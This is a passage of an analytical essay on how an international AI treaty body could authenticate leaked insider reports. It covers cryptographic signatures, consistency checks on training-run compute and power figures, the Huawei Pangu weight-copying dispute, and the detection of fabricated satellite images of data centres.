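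Ordinary hashing protects short codes only weakly. A graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so someone who stole the lodged list could try all 1.1 trillion codes within minutes and put valid ones in forged copies. A deliberately slow hash would help. If each attempt took one second, one computer would need about 35,000 years to try every code, and 10,000 computers would need about three and a half years. Hashing the codes for a memo with 5,000 readers would take the developer 83 minutes of computing, which seems acceptable for sensitive documents.

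The number of hashes still shows how many people received a document, unless the developer adds dummy codes. Padding the list to 100,000 entries would raise the chance of a successful guess to only about 9 in 100 million.

Showing the leaked copy itself to the developer would still reveal the source. The MIRI draft would make this likely, since it requires the verification body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A safer rule would have the body test the copy and then share only a summary in its own words. Even a summary might not protect the source if only six people had read the document.

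A dishonest developer could also lodge the wrong codes so real leaks would fail the test. Employees could catch this by having the body test their own copies during the protected visits that Baker and colleagues propose. But a party that hides a whole project will lodge no codes for it, so the test, like a daily commitment, is least useful for the most important leaks.

A treaty does not need a different code for each reader. If every copy of a memo had the same secret code, the test would authenticate the memo just as well without identifying anyone. Separate codes make sense only if developers insist on using them for their own security.

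### Ring signatures

Ring signatures, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman introduced in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), do not require the developer to mark anything. In the paper's example, a cabinet member wants to convince a journalist that a story about the prime minister's escapades comes from a member of the cabinet, without revealing which one.

An ordinary digital signature identifies the holder of one key. A ring signature shows only that the signer holds one of the keys in a chosen group, the ring. The signer needs the other members' public keys but not their permission, and they need not know about it. For an engineer who wants to sign a leaked file, it works like this:

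1. She collects the public keys of everyone in the ring, including her own. Each public key defines a calculation that anyone can do forwards but only the key's owner can reverse.
2. Her software hashes the file and uses the hash to set up an equation with one slot for each member.
3. For every colleague, the software picks a random number, does that colleague's calculation forwards and puts the result in the slot.
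4. The software works out what her own slot must contain to make the equation true. It then uses her secret key to find a number that produces that result.
5. She sends the file with the full list of numbers. The verification body does every calculation forwards and checks that the equation holds.

Her number looks as random as the others, so nobody could tell from the signature which member made it, even with unlimited computing power. If anyone changes the file, the equation no longer holds. With common 2,048-bit keys, each number takes about 256 bytes, so a signature for a ring of 5,000 people is about 1.3 megabytes, though newer schemes produce much smaller signatures.

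A ring of all 5,000 staff protects the engineer well, but the signature could have come from someone in catering who knows nothing about training runs. A signature from a ring of the 12 people who run large training jobs would be much better evidence, but the employer would have only 12 people to question.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI developers publicly asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). An early copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 are anonymous and appear only with their employer's name. Readers have to trust the organisers that these people work where the list says they do, but ring signatures would let readers check this for themselves.

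Another weakness of ordinary ring signatures is that nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same person. One bribed employee could sign 200 reports that appeared to come from 200 colleagues. *Linkable* ring signatures fix this by adding a tag that is always the same for a given key, so the body can count distinct signers. The tag makes the signer less anonymous, because an employer who obtains an employee's secret key can calculate her tag and compare it with the one on the report.

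Every member of the ring also needs a public key that outsiders can trust. If the developer issues the keys, it could keep copies of the secret keys or add keys for invented employees. Staff could instead make their own keys and register them with the verification body, but having a key would look suspicious unless enough of them did this.

### Proof of a company email account

Most employees have no such key, but they do have a work email address. Mail servers sign many messages using DKIM, and an employee can use one of these to make a zero-knowledge proof that she has a message with a valid signature from the developer's mail server and an address at the developer in the sender field. The proof would not reveal the address or the text. ZK Email, an open-source project, provides software for making such proofs. The proof can include the hash of a leaked file, so that nobody can attach the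 proof to a different file.

The body would again want to count distinct people, but a simple hash of the email address would not be a safe tag, because the developer could hash all 5,000 staff addresses and see which one matched. A tag based on the message's signature would be harder to guess, but the developer's mail server may have kept a copy of the message, and an employee with two messages could make two tags. The safest approach is for each employee to register a secret in advance, although this loses much of the convenience of email.

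The proof shows only that someone had a message from the account. The report could come from a former employee who kept old mail or a hacker who stole it. thezvi's *AI #192*, an October 2026 edition of a newsletter on AI, reported that security testers had broken into Anthropic's Slack, its internal chat system, through flaws in other companies' software. Employees can also lend out their credentials. SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024) reported prosecutors' allegation that a colleague of the Google engineer Linwei Ding scanned Ding's badge to make him seem to be in the office while he was in China.

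### A real employee with a fake file

Even perfect proof of employment shows only that an employee vouches for a file. The employee may have fabricated the file with a language model. Someone may also have deceived, bribed or threatened the employee into signing it.

States do recruit people inside technology companies. A US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of spying for Saudi Arabia (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022, *Former Twitter worker convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia*). Ding allegedly received $14,800 a month from a Chinese firm for about a year and a half, or roughly $266,000 plus bonuses. A state could afford a bribe of that size, but it is about 500 times the $530 that an anonymous planted report would cost, even at a thousand times Dougan's price per article.

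A more recent case involves an AI developer, though no public evidence ties the case to a state. In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, for allegedly planting a recording device at the company (Goswami, 2026, *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*). Staff found the device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to a Justice Department press release reposted by CFW (2026) as *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. A court has yet to decide whether he planted the device.

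None of these men is alleged to have planted false evidence. But each worked for the company at the time of the alleged conduct, so each could have passed a test of employment. Recordings of executives would also give a forger real voices to clone, along with the kind of names and jargon that made the Pikesville clip convincing.

The verification body could give more weight to a file that several employees had signed with linkable signatures. A state that wanted three signatures on a fake would have to recruit three people, any of whom might confess. But an honest insider would also have to find two willing colleagues, and asking the wrong person could expose the insider. The body should therefore count extra signatures in a file's favor but not require them before investigating.

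Unlike lodged codes, ring signatures can still work when a party hides a project. An engineer on a secret training run may have a company key like everyone else, and she can use it to sign a file that the developer left out of all its lodged records. The body would then know that a real employee had probably vouched for the file, and it could look for corroboration.

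## Checking alleged training records against computing power, electricity, money and scaling laws

An employee who signs a leaked training log vouches for its figures, including the size of the model, the amount of text, the number of chips and the dates. These figures constrain each other, because a model of a given size needs a certain amount of computing and a cluster can do only so much in a month. A verification body can check whether the figures are consistent without telling the developer anything, so the check does not endanger the source.

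### The arithmetic of a training run

For most language models, a short formula gives the computing that a training run needs:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more FLOP. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, mainly comparing tokens with each other, so it slightly understates the total.

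A second formula gives what a cluster can supply:

available FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes to useful work. Chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so large training runs commonly reach only 30–50%. An H100's peak speed is about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, and twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers.

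Anyone checking a log has to know which number format its figures are based on. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, assumes that H100s run at half their peak speed, but its figures fit only the 8-bit peak. Half the 8-bit peak equals the full 16-bit peak, which no real training run reaches.

### A record that passes

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The H800 has slower connections to other chips but the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

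The run needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing by 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly 35% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did part of the work with 8-bit numbers, so the true utilisation was lower, but the run was feasible either way.

The report's other figures also agree with each other:

| Figure in the report | Check |
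|---|---|
| 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training | 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion |
| 3.7 days per trillion tokens | 180,000 chip-hours on 2,048 chips is 88 hours |
| Pre-training took less than two months | 14.8 × 3.7 days is 55 days |
| Full training cost $5.576 million | 2.788 million chip-hours, including later stages, at $2 each |

Someone who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would conclude that each chip had run at six times its 16-bit peak, and would wrongly reject this record as impossible. An insider's log may give only the total number of parameters, so the body would have to find out what kind of model the log describes.

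AI models can do such checks quickly, but they also make mistakes. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes an AI fact-checker that checked a claim that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours. The fact-checker noticed that this figure was a thousand times too high. On 2,048 chips, it would have meant 155 years of training. But the fact-checker also wrongly stated that DeepSeek's paper omits the $5.6 million cost, and the human reviewer who approved the verdict did not mention this error. A tired engineer could also have written "2,788M" by mistake, so such an error is weak evidence of forgery.

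### A record that fails

Suppose, as an invented example, that a leaked log describes a run of 10^26 FLOP that took 30 days on 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips could supply:

10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 10^25 FLOP

The figure in the log is ten times that. To reach it, the chips would have had to run at 390% of their 16-bit peak, or 195% of their 8-bit peak, which no improvement in software could achieve.

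The log could still come from an honest insider. The run may have continued from an earlier one, and the 10^26 figure may cover both. The 10,000 chips may be only those at one of several sites, or the engineer may have copied a planned total into a record of actual use. The verification body should ask the source about the contradiction before it rejects the report, although a forger could offer the same explanations.

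### Electricity and money

If a log includes power use or costs, the body can check those too. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling might double that to 1.4 kilowatts. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, and DeepSeek assumed that renting a chip costs $2 an hour. The table applies these figures to four training runs. The prices for DeepSeek's chips are only a guide, because DeepSeek used H800s rather than H100s.

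| Run | Power | Electricity used | Price of the chips | Rent for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 pre-training: 2,048 chips, 54 days | 2.9 MW | 3.7 GWh | $64 million | $5.3 million |
| The failing log: 10,000 chips, 30 days | 14 MW | 10 GWh | $310 million | $14 million |
| A feasible run of 10^26 FLOP: 100,000 chips, 29 days | 140 MW | 98 GWh | $3.1 billion | $140 million |
| A run of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit: 4,000 chips, 8.4 days | 5.6 MW | 1.1 GWh | $125 million | $1.6 million |

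The last row assumes the speed DeepSeek achieved. At that speed, 4,000 chips would take more than a week to reach the limit, compared with the three days the MIRI draft implies.

Costs are easy to misread because the same training run can be priced in several ways. DeepSeek's $5.576 million is what renting the chips for the final training run would have cost, and the company says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. A leaked invoice for the purchase of $64 million of chips would therefore not contradict it. A leaked budget for a run of 10^26 FLOP that included only $14 million for renting H100s would be suspicious, because the rent should be about ten times as high.

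A developer's power consumption can also show whether it could have done computing that it didn't declare. Baker and colleagues would use power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre did, then check whether the declared training runs add up to that total. They list one unsolved problem with this method, which is how to determine the best utilisation a given job could reach on a given cluster and how much power it would then draw.

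The uncertainty matters because a small difference in utilisation can hide a large training run. Suppose a party declares that 10,000 H100s worked on an approved project for a month at 35% utilisation, when they could have reached 50%. The difference of 15 percentage points amounts to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost four times MIRI's upper limit.

### What scaling laws predict

Training logs usually record the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A scaling law estimates the loss that a run should reach. The best known comes from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a model called Chinchilla:

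loss = E + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and the amount of text grow.

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of DeepMind's graphs and found that the published constants did not fit it well. Suppose an insider alleges a run with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, which would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and just exceed MIRI's limit. The two sets of constants give these predictions:

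| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.91 |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 1.96 |

With the corrected constants, the sum is 1.82 + 0.07 + 0.07 = 1.96. A model with that loss gives the actual next token an average probability of about 14% (the geometric mean).

The two predictions differ by less than 0.05, but the losses of two very different runs could be just as close. Under the corrected formula, ten times as much computing, split evenly between a larger model and more text, would lower the loss only from 1.96 to 1.91. A check based on loss could therefore miss a tenfold exaggeration of the run's size, even if the model and its data closely resembled DeepMind's.

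The constants describe the particular collection of text that DeepMind used, and a developer's training data may not resemble it at all. Computer code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so a model trained mostly on code can have a loss well below E. The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, also affects the loss. If its tokens are 10% longer on average, each one is harder to predict, and an equally good model would have a loss of about 2.15. Investigators can correct for this by measuring loss per character, but only if they know which tokenizer the developer used.

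The Chinchilla work also suggested that a developer with a fixed computing budget should use about 20 tokens per parameter. Departing from this ratio does not make a log suspicious. DeepSeek-V3 used 400 tokens per active parameter, and developers often train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run afterwards.

### Hard limits and soft expectations

A cluster's computing power has a firm upper limit because chips cannot exceed their peak speed. Estimates of how much computing a particular capability needs are much less certain, since researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less.

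*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, that rate would cut the computing needed eightfold, and the plausible range gives reductions from threefold to 28-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traced most of the gain to one change in model design and found that small models had improved much more slowly. It is therefore unclear how far these averages apply to a secret project with few chips.

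DeepSeek-V3 shows how soft expectations can mislead. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If an insider had leaked its training log before publication, an investigator might have dismissed the log because 2,048 chips seemed too few for such a model, even though the log would have passed the hard check.

An allegation that a small cluster produced a surprisingly capable model should not count heavily against the source's credibility, because the developer may have found a better method or trained the model on another model's answers. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on answers from one of its R1 models to improve V3's reasoning. A developer can also save computing power by starting from a model that someone else has already trained.

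### The Pangu allegations

In July 2025, critics accused the Chinese technology company Huawei of doing this. Huawei had released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June. On 4 July, an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub alleging that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Alibaba's smaller Qwen-2.5 14B. Upcycling means copying parts of a small model into a larger one and continuing training.

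Calculating computing power cannot test the allegation that Huawei started from Alibaba's parameters. According to *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), Huawei claims in its documentation to have trained the model on 13 trillion tokens. Processing that many tokens takes the same number of FLOP whether the parameters start as random numbers or as Alibaba's.

Yoon and colleagues compared the models' weights instead. Each layer of a language model has four tables of numbers that control how it relates tokens to each other. They calculated the spread (standard deviation) of the numbers in each table at every layer, which gave each model four curves running from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves and measured the correlation between those of different models. A correlation of 1 means two curves have exactly the same shape.

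Pangu's curves had an average correlation of 0.927 with those of Qwen-2.5 14B. Most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although pairs within the Qwen family scored up to 0.9. The method also found strong similarities in cases where developers acknowledge building one model from another, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled.

It remains unclear who wrote the paper. *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* reported that Reuters could not contact HonestAGI or find out who was behind it. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. But the author's identity matters less than it would for a leaked memo, because both companies had published their weights, so anyone could download the two models and repeat the calculation.

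On 5 July, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation, saying that Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that Huawei had trained it on its own Ascend chips. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (Zhang, 2025) reports that HonestAGI had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. Huawei replied that it had used open-source code and labelled it properly. That would explain the notice, because a developer can use another company's code without using its weights, but it would not explain the correlation.

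Some Chinese developers argued that standard deviations were not enough to establish copying. The objection is reasonable, since each curve reduces millions of numbers per layer to a single number, and models with similar designs may develop similar curves. Later evidence supports the method in general. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports that the method classified 99.6% of cases correctly on a benchmark for detecting related models. However, none of the models in that benchmark had been rearranged internally, as someone might do to disguise a copy. The paper itself lists Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin".

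An anonymous account by a self-described Huawei employee then appeared on GitHub. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* summarizes the account, which alleged that a Huawei team had reused the weights of Qwen 2.5 and later those of DeepSeek-V3 for a model with 718 billion parameters. The employee also said that another team, which had fewer privileges, had trained large models from scratch on Huawei's chips, and reported hearing from colleagues that the first team had tried to remove traces of Qwen, partly by training on "dirty data".

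The account matches HonestAGI's analysis about Qwen, but this is weak corroboration. Anyone could have read the analysis before writing the account, and a language model could have invented the details about office politics. The allegation about DeepSeek-V3 is more useful because it goes beyond HonestAGI's claims, and anyone with the weights of the 718-billion-parameter model could check it by comparing them with DeepSeek's.

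Training on bad data might not hide such a copy. Zhang and Goldstein's method tries to line up the two models' tables of word meanings, then calculates how likely so close a match would be if the models were unrelated. In one test, they added so much random noise to a copy of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B that its score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The copy's match with the original was still more than 99% of the maximum possible.

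The dispute apparently remains unsettled. When the head of the Pangu project left Huawei, Digitimes' *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* recounted the allegations and the company's denial but no independent finding. A verification body would be better placed than the public to settle the dispute, because it could ask Huawei for versions of the model saved early in training. If the model was trained from scratch, those versions should not resemble Qwen.

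### Re-running parts of the training

With saved versions of a model, the verification body can test a training record directly. It picks two versions saved close together in training, trains the earlier one on its own chips with the data the developer says it used in between, and compares the result with the later one. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. Large differences suggest that the developer used other data or settings, or never did the training.

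Re-running 1% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take about 27,000 chip-hours, or 17 days on 64 chips, and cost about $53,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price per chip-hour. The body would need to choose the segments itself, after the developer had committed to hashes of the saved versions.

A dishonest developer can make a false record pass the re-run by exploiting the allowance for rounding or by choosing special data and code. Baker and colleagues list detecting such spoofing as an open problem.

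An anonymous insider can rarely provide the saved model versions needed to re-run training. Even at one byte per parameter, a single saved version of DeepSeek-V3 would fill about 670 gigabytes, and Baker and colleagues' whistleblower programme bars such copies. Re-running is therefore mainly useful for checking the records that a developer produces in its defence.

### What a consistent log commits its author to

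Most insider logs will consist only of numbers and text, which a language model can make consistent. It can reproduce or look up the formulas in this section and write a short program to apply them across thousands of lines. The easiest starting point for a forger is a genuine published record, such as DeepSeek's. A real log may even be less consistent than a forged one, because engineers restart jobs, round figures and mix up units.

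Suppose, using invented figures, that 98% of genuine logs and 90% of forged ones pass the arithmetic checks. If the body thought a log equally likely to be genuine or forged, a pass would raise the probability that it is genuine to only 52%, while a failure would lower it to 17%.

The checks are more valuable for forcing a forger to make claims that outside evidence could contradict. To repair the failing log of 10^26 FLOP, a forger could raise the number of chips from 10,000 to about 100,000. The log would then pass, but it would imply a data centre that draws 140 megawatts and contains about $3 billion of chips. Electricity companies, chip suppliers and builders would have records of such a site, and satellites might have photographed it. The forger could instead keep the 10,000 chips and extend the run to nearly ten months, but the site would then have to have used a lot of power for all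 that time.

A careful forger would allege a smaller training run. A run at MIRI's limit needs only 5.6 megawatts for a little over a week, which a building with other heavy equipment could hide. The forger could also attach the false log to a real data centre that draws 5.6 megawatts. The electricity company's records would match the log, but they would match an innocent explanation equally well, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

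Details that an outsider would not know are better evidence. Suppose a log records that the run crashed at 02:14 on 12 May and restarted three hours later. If the electricity company's meter shows the site's consumption falling sharply at 02:14 and recovering at about 05:14, the log's author probably had access to the site or its records. The match would be much weaker evidence if the electricity company had published its readings, or if the log had listed fifty crashes and only one fitted. The body should therefore write down which times it will check before requesting the meter data, and request readings for a longer period so that the electricity company cannot tell which night matters.

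## Fabricated satellite images and independent imaging

A 140-megawatt site would include a building large enough to photograph from orbit, so a forger whose training log implies such a site might attach a satellite image to the planted report. A rival state might also submit an image without a report. Unlike a memo or a voice recording, a satellite image shows a place that the verification body can look at again, by ordering a new picture from a company the accuser does not control.

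### How a false scene is made

In 2021, the geographer Bo Zhao and his colleagues showed that a model could fabricate satellite images of a real city. According to the University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021), the model learned how the streets and buildings on a map look from above by training on maps paired with satellite images. The team then used it to turn a map of Tacoma into satellite images that resembled Seattle or Beijing. The Seattle version had low-rise buildings and greenery.

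In principle, a model could draw a data centre from a site plan in the same way. Altering a real image takes less work, and the rest of the image still matches the real place. A forger might add cooling equipment to a picture of an ordinary warehouse. The simplest method is to put a false caption on an unaltered picture, for instance by presenting a lawful data centre as a secret one.

### Fakes from two wars

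India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. Pro-Pakistan accounts then shared a satellite image of Adampur, an Indian airbase, with two craters where a strike had supposedly destroyed an air-defence battery. The image got more than a million views on X. The analyst Damien Symon pointed out that no crater was visible in a Sentinel-2 image taken on 11 May, after the ceasefire. Sentinel-2 is a group of European satellites whose images are free. Each pixel is ten metres across, so this comparison could rule out only large craters.

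Another image supposedly showed a fighter jet that Pakistan had hit at the same base. According to NDTV's *Little to show post Operation Sindoor, Pakistan tries hard again*, Symon found that the image dated from March, before the conflict. It showed a different type of jet undergoing maintenance, next to soot from engine tests.

More fakes appeared during the US-Israeli war with Iran in early 2026. Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" images of an American radar in Qatar that a drone had supposedly destroyed. The German broadcaster DW matched the "before" image to a Google Earth picture of a US naval base in Bahrain from 10 February 2025. The "after" image was an AI-altered version of the same picture. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reported that cars stood in identical positions in both images.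 AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* noted that the altered version had extra buildings and carried Google's SynthID watermark.

The base in Bahrain really was damaged. AAP reported that genuine satellite images showed damage to several parts of it, including the white dome in the Tehran Times picture. Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* reported that pictures from Planet Labs, an American satellite company, showed damage to the US system. A verification body that exposes a fake image should therefore disregard the image but still examine the site.

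Another fake image from the war with Iran seemed to show that attackers had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran kept its real jets elsewhere. The researcher Tal Hagin noticed that the coordinates on the image were gibberish. Md. Touhidul Islam, of the fact-checking site Dismislab, tested the image with the SynthID tool and found that AI had made it. By then, one post of the image had more than 224,000 reactions.

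These forgers were careless. A state could alter a picture from its own satellite, so nobody would find the original on Google Earth.

### Checks on the image itself

Satellites follow predictable paths, and public databases list the orbits of most commercial ones. If a report claims that a particular satellite took a picture at 10:40 on 3 March, the verification body can calculate whether the site was in range. From an altitude of 500 kilometres, a satellite that tilts its camera by 30 degrees can photograph places about 290 kilometres to either side of its track. Many satellites also pass over a given latitude at the same local time each day. Sentinel-2 does so at around 10:30 in the morning, so if a Sentinel-2 picture is dated 3 p.m., at least the time is wrong. A forger can pass both checks by looking up when the satellite really passed over the site and using that time.

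Shadows give another test of the date and time. On flat ground:

shadow length = height of the object / tan(elevation of the sun)

At 40 degrees north, the midday sun is about 73 degrees above the horizon on 21 June and 27 degrees on 21 December. A 20-metre building therefore casts a midday shadow of 6 metres in June and 40 metres in December. Even if analysts don't know the building's height, shadows on level ground should all point the same way, and taller objects should cast longer ones. A forger who starts with a real picture from the claimed date only has to get the shadows of the added objects right, and can calculate them the same way.

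Older pictures of the site are harder to get round. Large data centres commonly take about two years to build, and pictures taken during that time show the work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these sites, has compiled a history of the construction of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, *Huawei Horinger*, on which the table is based. The table's last column counts only the power available to computers in buildings that seem to be running.

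| Date | What the images showed | Estimated power |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | None |
| February 2025 | Building 1 is structurally complete and others are under construction | None |
| June 2025 | Fans are turning at Building 1 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Fans are turning at Building 4, with cars parked outside | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Fans are turning at Building 5 | 170 MW |

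If an anonymous image shows a large finished data centre where last month's Sentinel-2 picture shows a field, the image is false. Layout can also expose a fake. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* found that the real base was far larger than the one pictured and that no part of it had the same arrangement of buildings. However, a party that fills an existing factory with chips may leave almost no construction history to check.

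The verification body can also ask the satellite company for its original file, which normally records which satellite took the picture, when, and at what angle. The file often includes near-infrared light, which healthy plants reflect strongly, so if someone painted a building over a field in a screenshot, the original would still show the field. This check is much weaker when the accuser is a state that took the picture with its own spy satellite, because the accuser also controls the original.

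### Ordering new pictures

All these checks test the picture that the accuser chose to send, while a new picture of the site would test the allegation itself. Nobody can move a large building and its cooling plant in a week, and if the accused party demolished them, older pictures would show what had stood there.

After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, images online seemed to show the main civilian terminal on fire. The American company Vantor told the news agency AFP that its own satellite pictures helped confirm the images were fake. The IAEA routinely uses satellite images to assess what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

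The verification body could order three kinds of image:

- Optical images look like ordinary photographs. Analysts need pixels of 30 centimetres or smaller to count the fans on cooling equipment.
- Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes. They work at night and through cloud, and they show structures well, but their images have no natural colour and are harder to interpret.
- Thermal images show heat. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which has to leave the building somewhere.

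Thermal imaging might show whether a building is in use, which an optical image often cannot. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* leaves HotSat-2's use on data centres to future research, so we can't yet assume that it can tell a data centre from a factory that gives off as much heat.

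A recent high-resolution optical image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. The earlier example had 200 planted reports and 5 genuine ones, so imaging all 205 sites at $3,000 each would cost $615,000. The body could make 20 inspections in that example, but had 20 false candidates and 4 genuine ones. If new images showed no suitable building at 12 of the false sites, it could inspect all 12 remaining sites. With 1,000 planted reports, ruling out the same share of false candidates would raise the average number of genuine sites inspected from 0.8 to 1.8.

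Forgers would adapt by naming real buildings. A new picture would then confirm that the building exists and perhaps that it has large fans on the roof, but an innocent cold store could match that description equally well. New pictures are most useful for exposing an invented site or a faked picture that adds equipment to a real one, and much less useful against a false story about a real site.

An imaging company's home government might learn about an order and warn the accused party, or press the company to alter the result. The body could buy images from companies in two rival countries and compare them. It could also order images of many sites on a regular schedule, so that a single order would not reveal which site an insider had named.

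### Reading a data centre from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Its researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units, measure the fans and then calculate:

power for computers = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

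The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity.

Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would probably use between 71 and 140. A mistake about the type of equipment can cause a much bigger error. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

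Such analysis has revealed a good deal about the Huawei campus, even though China publishes little about its data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. One zone had far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded that its buildings probably did not hold powerful AI chips. They estimated that four buildings in the other zones could support 286 megawatts of computers. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives similar figures for the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts).

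Cottier and Bye also found signs that three of the four buildings were running. Vapour seemed to be rising from at least one cooling tower, and some fans had coloured "ghosts". The ghosts appear because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and a moving blade shifts in between. A forger who pastes in fans from another picture could easily forget such details. Checking for them would also help expose a party that put dummy cooling units on an empty warehouse to prompt a wasted inspection.

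Estimates of computing capacity are much rougher than estimates of power, because nobody can see the chips. Cottier and Bye inferred the types of chip from Huawei's sales and estimated that the operating buildings had the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Such an estimate can show that a site is far too large to be a 4,000-chip facility, but it cannot confirm the exact number of chips listed in a leaked log.

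Images can also contradict what a company says about its own site. The Federation of American Scientists compared pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. The builder said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The steel did not seem to be nearing completion until August, although the builder may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial pictures from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines where, by the federation's account, permits allowed 15. A satellite picture from October showed 12.

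### What satellites miss

Many violations leave nothing to photograph. A lawful data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model. A developer that lies about a safety test changes nothing outside the building. Satellites may also miss a brief event, such as trucks taking chips away at night, if none passes overhead at the right time.

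The small size of some illegal data centres is probably the most serious problem for a strict treaty. The Federation of American Scientists studied data centres of at least 50–100 megawatts because smaller ones can fit into ordinary commercial buildings. A training run at the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty would need only about 5.6 megawatts, and the 16 chips the draft allows outside monitored facilities would use about as much power as a few homes' electric heating. Satellites can therefore help check a report about a hidden data centre of 100 megawatts, but could easily miss one just large enough to break the treaty.

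Even large sites are missing from public lists. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The researchers may not have reached a data centre yet, so its absence from the database is no evidence that a party has hidden it.

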